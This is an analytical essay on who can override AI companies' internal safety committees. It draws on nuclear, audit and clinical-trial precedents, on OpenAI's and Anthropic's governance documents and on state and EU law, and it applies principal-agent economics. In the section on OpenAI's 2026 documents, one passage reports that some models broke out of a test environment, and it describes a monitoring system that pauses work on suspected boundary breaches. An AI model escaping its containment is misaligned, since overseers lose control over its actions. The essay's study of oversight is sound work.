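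Under older rules for US nuclear plants, a disagreement between the safety committee and the plant manager was reported only within the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Technical Specification 6.5.1.2* (1992) describes the review committee at the South Texas plant, which advised the plant manager on all nuclear safety matters. The manager appointed its members from senior staff in six fields, including engineering, operations and maintenance, and the member responsible for quality assurance could not be its chair. Specifications of this period commonly let the manager overrule the committee, but required prompt written notice of the disagreement to a higher body in the company.

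The notice meant that a manager couldn't settle the dispute without executives knowing. But those executives also wanted the plant to keep running, so the notice was a weaker check than a report to a regulator. The manager could also choose the committee's members, which limited its independence, but couldn't abolish the committee because the plant's technical specifications required it. Those specifications are part of the operating licence, so ignoring them breaches the licence, and a company has to ask the regulator before changing them.

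Both kinds of notice depend on the person who overruled the committee, or that person's employer, to report it. US securities law requires auditors to report some illegal acts to the SEC themselves if the company doesn't. The rule applies when an auditor finds an illegal act that materially affects the accounts, neither management nor the board corrects it in time, and the failure is serious enough to justify a critical audit report or the auditor's resignation. The auditor must then report its conclusions to the board, and the company has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns. The auditor can't be sued privately over the report's contents, but the SEC can fine it for wilfully failing to send the report.

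A board can also avoid having to report an override by never asking the committee for advice. EMIR makes this harder by listing decisions on which the committee must advise. The board can instead press the committee to soften its advice. This is harder to prevent, because if the committee agrees to a compromise, the board has no override to report.

### Advice alone

Clinical trials often have a *data monitoring committee*, a group of experts who examine the results as they come in and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor, usually the drug company, sets up the committee (RAPS, *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees*) and makes the final decision on whether to stop (McDermott Will & Emery, *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring*, 2024). FDA regulations require such a committee only for certain emergency research (Hall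 Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024), and most other sponsors could legally do without one.

In its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA advises sponsors to report to the agency every committee recommendation that concerns a product's safety. The guidance isn't binding, so a sponsor that rejects a committee's recommendation without reporting it hasn't necessarily broken any rule. The sponsor may still have to report the facts behind the recommendation, such as a higher rate of unexpected serious side effects among patients who took the drug. The FDA can also ask for the committee's minutes after the trial, according to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, but by then the patients have already faced the risk.

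These committees have more influence than their legal position suggests. They often know which patients received the drug when the sponsor doesn't, so a sponsor who rejects their advice may have less information than the committee. Sponsors also answer to bodies with more power than these committees. An IRB can suspend a trial after unexpected serious harm, and the sponsor can't lift that suspension. The FDA later decides whether the company may sell the drug.

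### Whether the rules would work in an AI company

An AI company could adopt any of these rules, but it couldn't supply the outside authority that makes most of them binding. A university can't repeal a federal regulation, and a plant manager can't rewrite an operating licence, but an AI company's directors can usually repeal a rule they adopted themselves.

Stock exchanges could in principle require companies to have a safety committee, without a new regulator. They already apply a similar rule for audit committees, because Congress made an independent audit committee a condition of listing shares and left the exchanges to apply it. An insurer or a large customer could also require a safety committee, but a company that didn't need the listing, the insurance or the customer could refuse. A regulator can also bargain for a committee in a settlement, as the FTC did with Facebook, but the FTC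 could do so only because it already had a strong case against the company.

The research ethics rule is the most attractive model but the hardest to transfer to AI companies. A university may review hundreds of studies a year, and losing one rarely threatens its finances. An AI company may depend on a single new model for much of its revenue and its competitive position, so its managers would have far more reason to attack a refusal, replace the people who made it, or look for a second committee.

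None of the six arrangements gives a committee inside a company a binding refusal over the company's main product. Where the committee deals with the core business, as at a clearing house, a reactor or a drug company, it only advises, and an outside regulator can refuse a licence or an approval. Lawmakers may have doubted that an internal committee could withstand the pressure, or they may have thought the regulator made a stronger committee unnecessary. An AI company that can release a model without anyone's permission has no such regulator, so if it copied only the advisory committee, it would leave out the stronger part of the system, which is the regulator's power to refuse.

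The committees also answer different questions. An IRB weighs the risks to the people in a study against the likely benefits, and HHS tells it not to consider the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. An AI safety committee has to consider much the same kind of effects, because much of the danger lies in what strangers may do with a model after its release. Auditors apply accepted accounting standards, while a safety committee may have to argue about the standard as well as the result. The safety committee will probably make more mistakes, which is an argument against making its refusals final. But the directors who would overrule it face the same uncertainty, usually with less expertise.

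An AI company could still use a one-way veto for decisions that resemble individual studies, such as whether to run a hazardous experiment or give one customer access to a dangerous capability. Each refusal would cost the company less than cancelling a flagship model. The committee would get practice in refusing requests, and the company would get practice in accepting those refusals, before a major release was at stake.

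Control over experts is easier to copy. A board could let its safety committee choose and pay the outside evaluators who test a model, and forbid management to dismiss them. A company could also promise to report every override to a regulator or an independent evaluator. EMIR's requirement to report "promptly" would be too slow for a downloadable model, because a clearing house can reverse a bad change to its risk model but a company can't reverse the release of a downloadable one. An AI company would need to give notice, with reasons, a fixed number of days before the release.

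The committee would also have to give a written opinion on every major release, so that the board couldn't avoid the duty by not asking. Its members would need permission to contact the outside body themselves, despite any confidentiality agreements. The outside body would need either the power to stop the release or the freedom to publish what it had learned, because otherwise the board could send the notice and still release the model on schedule.

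## What AI companies' own rules say

Federal rules stop a university from overruling its ethics board when the board rejects research, but no comparable law protects a safety committee in an AI company. The committee has only the powers that the company's own documents give it, and only until the company changes them. OpenAI's documents need the closest reading because they have changed several times and the attorneys general of California and Delaware turned parts of them into commitments.

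### OpenAI's rules before its restructuring

Under the framework that OpenAI (2023) adopted in December 2023, a team of specialists tested the company's models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG's chair sent each case, with a draft of possible next steps, to the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, who made the final decision. The board could reverse that decision.

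The SAG could cite two limits if it opposed a release. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. But proposals to change the framework went through the same steps as any other decision, so leadership could move the limits unless the board objected. The board was supposed to receive a monthly report and documents about decisions without having to ask.

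OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, according to OpenAI's summary of safety commitments (2025). At first the committee only made recommendations to the board. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was its chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Altman was not a member. The committee would, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

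"Along with the full board" could mean that the committee and the board could each delay a launch alone, or that they could do so only together. The committee could delay a launch that most directors wanted only if the first reading is correct. According to the same announcement, the SSC would also approve a new, integrated safety framework.

Under the next version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". After reviewing a model, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The framework forbids releasing a highly capable model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the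 chief executive or delegate also decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and can release the model without breaking the procedure even if the SAG finds them inadequate.

The 2025 rules kept the 2023 wording of the board's power to reverse decisions but reduced its other rights. Leadership no longer has to consult the board when choosing the SAG's members, and the decision rules no longer include the monthly report or the documents the board received automatically. The SSC now gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, which helps only if its members know what to ask for. Changes to the framework still follow the ordinary procedure, in which the SAG recommends and leadership decides, with no separate step for the SSC's approval.

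Employees' access to information shrank too. The 2023 rules made reports and decisions visible within the company, with redactions where needed. Under the 2025 rules, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information. An executive who rejects the SAG's advice must still expect that employees who ask may find out.

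### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. Five paragraphs of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) concern who can stop a release.

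Paragraph 8 says the PBC's charter must require that, on safety and security matters, the board consider only the company's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This clause limits the reasons directors may use, but it doesn't give the SSC any power over the directors.

That power comes from paragraph 9. The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, with the authority that the nonprofit's board granted it in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024. Directors sign such a resolution without holding a meeting. The nonprofit and the PBC must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

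Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to be a director of the nonprofit but not of the PBC. The chair can observe all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the information that the PBC's directors regularly get. Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to this authority.

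Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Kolter was otherwise the only difference between the two boards. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors of the Foundation, and all except Kolter also joined the PBC's board. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance". It also means that most of the people who oversee the PBC on the nonprofit's behalf sit on the PBC's own board.

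Paul Christiano filled the second seat in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the SSC and observe the PBC's board without a vote. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP director" ("NFP" being the nonprofit), which could exclude Christiano, a new appointment, if it means someone who was already on the board in 2025. Delaware's version doesn't raise this doubt because it requires only that two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, stay off the PBC's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

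### OpenAI's 2026 documents

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, meant to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. For EU purposes, it makes the board of an Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing severe risks. For details on release decisions, it refers to the same appendix of the April 2025 framework, which lets leadership decide and the board reverse those decisions. It gives the SSC a weaker role in changing the rules than the 2024 announcement had promised. Staff or executives may propose changes, the legal department runs the process, and the SSC sees material updates "for oversight", but the procedure doesn't require its approval.

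Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called the new document a "watered-down" version of the old one. It noted, among other differences, that the new text doesn't make the SAG responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI (2026) had described the older framework as the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new one as applying parts of that framework to legal requirements. Both descriptions can be true. The concern is that a company may feel freer to depart from the older document because it wrote the newer one to meet its legal duties.

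The older document was also out of date. It described the SSC as a committee of "the OpenAI Board of Directors", although OpenAI now had two boards, and it didn't include the SSC's power to halt a release. In August 2026, after some of its models had broken out of a test environment, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated a model as Critical, the highest risk level, for the first time. The April 2025 version was still in force, although OpenAI had expected to update it again before any model reached that level.

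The August announcement introduced one new power to stop work. If OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This favours caution, because staff are expected to stop when they are unsure, without having to persuade an executive first. But the announcement doesn't name anyone who must approve a restart, which leaves the pause less protected once it has begun.

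### Can the nonprofit's board overrule its own committee?

The SSC's power over the PBC is reasonably clear. If the contract follows the memorandum, the PBC's executives and directors can't lift a halt the SSC has imposed. The memorandum doesn't let the SSC force a release the PBC doesn't want.

The wording still doesn't settle what happens if the committee says nothing. An "approval right" suggests a release has to wait for the committee's consent, while a power to halt suggests it can go ahead unless the committee objects. The difference may not matter for a flagship model, because company leaders brief the committee on major releases. It could matter for a training run or a model that only OpenAI's staff use, since the committee may not hear about it in time to object. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

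The public documents don't settle whether the nonprofit's board can overrule the SSC. One argument that it can is that the board granted the committee its authority by resolution, and a board can ordinarily amend or withdraw such a grant. The memorandum seems to imply this power, because a duty to give notice of changes would be pointless if the board couldn't make any. The framework also lets the board reverse decisions. In context, those are leadership's decisions, so the clause doesn't clearly cover the SSC's, but it shows that OpenAI meant the full board to have final authority.

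There is also a reasonable argument that the board can't overrule the SSC. Paragraph 11 states that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release, which would be an odd description if the board could lift any halt. The rules that keep the chair off the PBC's board would also achieve little if a board made up mostly of PBC directors could overrule the chair's committee. OpenAI also made these commitments to a state official. It can't end the memorandum without the Attorney General's written consent, and disputes about it go to a court in San Francisco.

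Whether a board can override a safety committee's refusal may depend on how it does so. The California memorandum treats the several possible methods differently.

| What the nonprofit's board might do | What the memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| Reduce or end the SSC's authority | Advance notice of any material change; ending it would arguably break the promise that it will continue |
| Lift one halt and leave the SSC's authority as it is | Nothing explicit |
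| Replace members of the SSC | Nothing explicit, except that the chair must stay off the PBC's board |
| Agree with the PBC to amend the contract | A copy of any material amendment, "promptly" |
| Decline to enforce the contract if the PBC ignores a halt | Nothing explicit |

Delaware's commitments also require advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". This might cover some of these steps, but probably not reversing a single decision.

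Even when OpenAI must notify California of a change to the SSC's authority, the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice of some other events, including a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, and the nonprofit's agreement to move either headquarters out of the state. OpenAI could give one day's notice before weakening the SSC. The Attorney General has no right of approval. He could go to court, since he supervises charities and has the memorandum to rely on, but a court might need longer to act than OpenAI needs to release a model.

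The directors' duties also limit an override. Directors of the nonprofit must act in support of its mission, so they couldn't properly lift a halt because the PBC needed the revenue. But they could still argue that people would benefit from having the model sooner, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. These arguments are more persuasive, and some directors would sincerely believe them.

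Whether the board can overrule the SSC also depends on how many directors sit on the committee. When the restructuring took effect, the nonprofit's board had eight directors. If the SSC still had the four members OpenAI named in 2024, the other four would have needed at least one of them to form a majority of the full board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, who sit on both boards, and Christiano followed in September. If nobody left in the meantime, the board now has eleven directors, five of them on the SSC. Christiano's appointment brought more expertise and independence to the committee, but the board's expansion also allows the six directors outside it to overrule a united committee if all six, including Altman, vote together.

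Under the published texts, the board can probably overrule the SSC if it gives reasons connected with the mission and accepts the risk of a dispute with the attorneys general. The consent and the contract could change that conclusion, which is a good reason for OpenAI to publish both. Even a consent that forbade overrides would offer limited protection, because the board that signed it could replace it. The contract is a little stronger because the PBC must agree to any amendment, but the same people make up most of both boards.

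The nonprofit's board also influences what the SSC can find out. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two about how much that is. The board could use this power to give the SSC its own experts, though there is no public sign that it has.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company says version 3.3 took effect in May 2026. Under the versions in force in 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect a majority of its directors.

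The third version, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026 and still describes as voluntary, made it harder to insist on a pause. Anthropic had previously committed to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic rolled back this commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. The argument is serious, but anyone inside the company who wants to refuse can no longer point to a rule that requires a pause, and may now have to show that pausing would do more good than harm when competitors don't pause.

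*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under the new policy both the board and the Trust must approve a release if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that its marginal risk is small. Either can therefore block the release. *Marginal risk* is the danger that a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The rule applies where a company is most likely to persuade itself to accept a risk, and it is the closest thing to a one-way veto in these AI companies' rules.

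The rule is weak because someone has to decide whether marginal risk played a part. If management concludes that a model is safe enough without relying on marginal risk, the extra approvals aren't needed. The board can also change the policy. The original 2023 version required the board to consult the Trust first, but not to get its consent.

The Trust can now check what management tells it. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets it request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). This resembles an audit committee's control over its auditor, except that Anthropic adopted the rule voluntarily.

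OpenAI's framework addresses the same temptation by requiring disclosure. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The SAG and leadership can do this through the ordinary procedure, without extra approval from the board or the SSC.

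### Other companies

The 2025 frameworks of four other large developers were less specific about who makes the final decision. Of the four, Google DeepMind's gave the most weight to an internal body's refusal. Once a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, the company could release it generally only after an internal governance body had found the safety case adequate. The bodies the framework named for such work included the company's AGI Safety Council, whose members come from within the company.

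At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, decided whether to release a model after receiving the test results and a recommendation. At Meta, researchers, product teams and other reviewers assessed the remaining risk, and a leadership team could then approve the release or ask for more work. xAI planned to appoint an "owner" for each major risk, but didn't set up a committee that could refuse a release.

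| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework and state agreements) | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | The SSC can halt a release; the board can reverse leadership's decision in either direction | The SSC, which can demand reports; California, if the SSC's authority changes materially |
| Anthropic (2024–26 policies) | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk is part of the case | The board, at least by changing the policy | The board and the Trust |
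| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Not specified | Governments, in some cases of serious public danger |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified, apart from the board's general oversight | The board and internal audit, through ordinary oversight |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
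| xAI (2025) | Owners of particular risks | Not specified | Not specified | Possibly law enforcement, in an emergency |

Where a framework doesn't specify who can reverse a decision, ordinary company law applies, so executives can overrule their staff and the board can overrule the executives. Google DeepMind's governance body probably couldn't stop a release for long if the company's most senior executives wanted it, because those executives could change the framework or the body's membership. Only OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules give a role in individual releases to people the chief executive can't dismiss.

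### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

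In risk governance, which covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, the median score was 20 per cent. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 75 per cent. This gap of 55 percentage points was the largest of the study's four areas, and it suggests that companies could improve their governance by copying one another, without new research.

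Companies scored especially low on having people inside who could challenge a release. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each got 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto.

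These numbers measure documents, and a company might follow good practices that it hasn't written down or ignore the ones it has. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that their scoring involved judgement and measured whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. They took their benchmark from earlier work led by one of them, Siméon Campos, so a company with a different idea of good risk management would score badly even if its approach worked. The study came out before Anthropic's third version and OpenAI's second framework.

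The scores also don't show who has the last word. A company could earn a respectable governance score by having a risk officer, an internal audit team and a board committee, and still let its directors overturn every refusal made on safety grounds. The scores are better evidence that companies leave important decisions vague than of which companies' safety committees could withstand pressure.

### What the new laws require

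Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the act doesn't require a safety committee or specify who must decide whether to release a model.

The act could still protect a refusal indirectly, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework that nobody could override the safety committee's refusal, overriding it would be a violation. SaferAI's researchers caution that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. And the company can rewrite the promise. It must publish a material change and its reasons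 within 30 days, so it could change the rule and release the model before the public learned of either.

OpenAI hasn't made such a promise in the framework it wrote for this law. The framework's provisions on responsibility and amendments omit the SSC's power to halt a release, and they refer to an appendix that lets the board reverse decisions. If California enforced those procedures as written, it would also be enforcing the board's override.

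SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but a release could still go ahead while the authorities considered the report. If employees who work on a company's most serious risks tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the company may not punish them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and inform their directors of them at least quarterly. A member of OpenAI's SAG whose advice the chief executive had rejected could use these protections. Members of the SSC probably couldn't, because they are directors, not employees.

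New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting serious incidents. The bill the legislature originally passed also banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's negotiated amendments removed the ban. It would have helped safety committees considerably, because directors may not knowingly have their company break the law. If a committee had found an unreasonable risk, the board would have had a legal reason to stop the release, and any director who wanted to go ahead would have had to dispute the finding itself.

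The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most demanding requirements for internal governance. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assign clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring severe risks, and for checking that the process works. A company can meet the oversight requirement with a board committee or another suitable independent body. The executive who monitors risk should not also run the research or product work that creates it. The code also requires signatories to give these people enough money, staff, computing power and information, which goes further than most companies' own rules.

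The code allows a company to go ahead with a model only if the company has determined that the severe risks are acceptable. This rule comes closer than anything else in the three texts to protecting a committee's refusal, but the company makes the determination itself, and senior executives or directors can replace the committee's negative finding with a positive one. They would have to justify that finding in a report to the EU's AI Office, which also receives signatories' frameworks. The European Commission can then demand further measures, fine the company or restrict EU sales of a model that the board has approved.

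## What theory predicts when advice can be overruled

A safety committee that expects the board to overrule it may investigate less or exaggerate what it finds. Economists study such problems with simple models in which a *principal* has the right to decide and an *agent* knows more about the facts. Here the board is the principal and the safety committee is the agent.

### When the power to overrule matters

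Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A board that knows little about a proposal does best to approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends, if their aims are similar enough, because its own guess would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. The board's power to overrule changes the outcome only when the board is informed.

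In their model, the board and the committee each choose how hard to investigate. The board learns the facts with probability *E*, and if it does, it picks the option it likes best, whatever the committee has found. The committee's work therefore affects the decision only with probability 1 − *E*, and its reward for investigating shrinks in proportion.

If the board gives up the right to overrule, the committee can always act on what it finds, and if it finds nothing, it can still take the board's suggestion. To the committee, that suggestion is worth a fraction β of its own preferred option, so its gain from investigating is proportional to 1 − β*E*, where *E* is the probability that the board is informed. If the board is informed half the time and β is 0.6, the committee's incentive is 0.5 when the board can overrule it and 0.7 when the board can't. If the board is informed nine times out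 of ten, the figures are 0.1 and 0.46, so a board that studies every case and substitutes its own view can leave the committee with very little reason to investigate.

The board may still want to keep control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, delegation encourages initiative but leads to some choices the principal dislikes. They expect that principals will keep decisions they understand well from experience, or on which they can't trust the agent. For an AI company these considerations conflict. Few directors can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, which favours delegation, but the board cares a great deal about a flagship release, which favours keeping control.

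The model fits a safety committee imperfectly. Its agent looks for projects it would enjoy carrying out, while a safety committee looks for reasons to stop, and the committee's members may care about getting the answer right even if nobody listens. Aghion and Tirole also contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and closer attention makes people behave better. A board can therefore check that its committee ran every test it promised without discouraging the members, because the discouragement comes from directors replacing the committee's judgement with their own.

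A bigger danger is probably that the board has two subordinates. Management proposes the release and the safety committee opposes it. Directors who know little about the dispute will follow whichever side they trust more, and they usually see far more of the chief executive. Management then holds the power to override in practice, even though it formally belongs to the directors. Overload and urgency make this worse. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the board papers before getting involved usually have to approve what those papers propose.

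A company can also let the board overrule the committee but deter it from doing so. Suppose the board loses 5 from an override, through delay, embarrassment and awkward questions from a regulator. It will accept a refusal if lifting it would gain the board 2, but not if lifting it would gain 10. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement "contingent delegation", and it falls between full control and full delegation in both initiative and loss of control. Special majorities and duties to report overrides work in much the same way. The board gains most from lifting a refusal when the product is most valuable, so a modest deterrent protects the committee's decisions on minor products but not on the flagship.

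### Why a board may gain by tying its hands

Even a committee that has investigated thoroughly may not tell the board everything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of this problem. An example with a uniform range of possibilities and quadratic losses shows how it works.

Suppose a new AI model needs between zero and ten months of safety testing, with every length equally likely. Let *x* be the right length by the board's standards, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0.3 means three months. Only the committee knows *x*, but it is more cautious than the board and wants *x* + *b*. The board's loss is the square of the difference between the length chosen and *x*, so an error of two months is four times as bad as an error of one.

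If the committee decides, it always chooses *x* + *b*, and the board loses *b*².

If the board decides after hearing advice, it can't take the advice literally. Suppose the committee wants an answer one month longer than the board does (*b* = 0.1). If the right answer for the board is four months, the committee will report five if it expects to be believed. A board that understands this will subtract a month, so the committee will report six, and so on, until precise reports are worthless. Crawford and Sobel proved that the committee can credibly report only which of a set of intervals contains the right answer.

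With *b* at 0.1, there can be two intervals, "less than three months" and "more than three months". The board chooses a test length at the midpoint of the reported interval, either 1.5 or 6.5 months. If the committee knows that the right length is exactly three months, it wants four, which is 2.5 months from either choice, so it is indifferent between the two reports. It prefers the shorter test when the right length is below three months and the longer test when it is above three, so it reports honestly.

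Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, sets out the general calculation. Advice in *N* intervals costs the board

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

and *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. For *b* = 0.1, two intervals pass this test (0.4) and three fail it (1.2). The cost of advice is therefore 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. Letting the committee decide costs only 0.010.

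At *b* = 0.3, even a report with only two intervals isn't credible. The committee wants three months more than the board does, so it would ask for the longer test almost regardless of the facts, and the board would learn nothing. The board's best guess is then five months, which gives it an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Letting the committee decide gives the board a loss of 0.090, so the board does slightly better by deciding alone.

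In the first case, the board gains from giving up its power to overrule the committee, because the committee conceals information when the board can correct it. Keeping that power lets the board avoid a small, predictable error, but the board loses most of the detail in what the committee knows. Compared with delegation, keeping the power gets worse as the two sides come closer to agreeing. For small *b*, the board's loss is roughly *b*/3 under advice and *b*² under delegation. If they disagree by only three days (*b* = 0.01), the loss is 33 times as large under advice.

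In this example, delegation beats advice whenever advice conveys any information. Advice becomes useless once *b* reaches 0.25, but delegation does better than deciding without advice until *b* is about 0.289. Wouter Dessein extended the comparison beyond this example in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), finding that a principal does better to delegate unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A board should therefore keep the decision if the committee has very different aims, or if the board already knows most of what the committee could tell it.

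The figure of 0.031 is also optimistic, because it assumes the most informative advice possible. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of this literature, explains that there is always another possible outcome, called babbling, in which the adviser's reports mean nothing and the listener ignores them, even if both want exactly the same thing. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes how this problem sustains itself when information takes effort to collect. A committee that expects the board to ignore it has no reason to investigate, and the board has no reason to heed a committee that hasn't investigated. Neither can fix this by changing its own behaviour alone, but delegation avoids the problem.

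Uncertainty about who decides can be worse than either clear rule. Ottaviani considers an adviser who doesn't know whether the listener will follow the advice literally or correct for the exaggeration in it. If the chance of a listener who corrects for it is *p*, the adviser overstates the answer by *b*/(1 − *p*), and the average loss to listeners is *b*²/(1 − *p*). With *b* at 0.1 and even odds, the committee asks for two extra months instead of one, and the expected loss doubles to 0.020. If there is only one chance in ten that the board will follow the advice literally, the loss rises to 0.100, which is more than the loss from having no advice. Vague phrases about a committee deciding "along with the full board" therefore encourage the committee to exaggerate in case its word turns out to be final.

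### Partial commitments

A board can also give up only part of its power by letting the committee choose the length of testing up to a limit. In Ottaviani's version of the problem, the best limit is 1 − *b*, and the board's loss falls to *b*² − 4*b*³/3. At *b* = 0.3, the committee may order up to seven months of tests, and the board loses 0.054, much less than under either full delegation or its own guess. *Random Cap* (2026) studies the same quadratic problem for a principal who is unsure which states of the world are likely, and allows the limit to be random. A company could hardly set its safety limits at random, but it can easily write a fixed limit into a committee's terms of reference.

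The board could instead keep the decision but rule out some of its own options. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) shows that this improves the advice a principal receives, and can leave the principal better off than delegating would. In the testing example, suppose the two sides disagree by three months, and the board announces that every model will get either 3.4 or 6.6 months of tests. The committee now asks for the shorter test when the right length is under two months, and for the longer one otherwise. Either test is longer than the board would choose after hearing the report, but the board follows the advice because it has no better option left. Its loss is 0.058, although ordinary advice was worthless at this level of disagreement.

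| Who decides the length of testing | Board's cost if the committee wants one month more (*b* = 0.1) | Board's cost if it wants three months more (*b* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| The board, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The board, after hearing advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The board, choosing between two lengths fixed in advance | 0.026 | 0.058 |
| The committee | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The committee, up to the best limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |

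Legislatures use another partial commitment, the *closed rule*, under which the full chamber can accept a committee's proposal or keep things as they are, but can't rewrite the proposal. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, found that this rule can encourage committees to gather information, so a parliament may restrict its own power out of self-interest.

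The effect of a closed rule on safety depends on what happens if the board and the committee don't agree. A model that the company hasn't released would stay unreleased. The board could accept the committee's conditions or drop the product, but it couldn't release the product with weaker safeguards, which amounts to a one-way veto. For a product already on sale, the same rule would let the board reject a recall and keep selling.

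Dessein's results are less favourable to one-way vetoes. He found that a principal who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto, unless its aims conflict extremely with the agent's. The agent shapes proposals to get past the veto, so some information is lost again. A board that cared only about its own goals might therefore prefer to hand the whole decision to a committee it trusted. The case for letting a second body block a decision is stronger if the purpose is to protect outsiders, who may want both bodies to have to agree.

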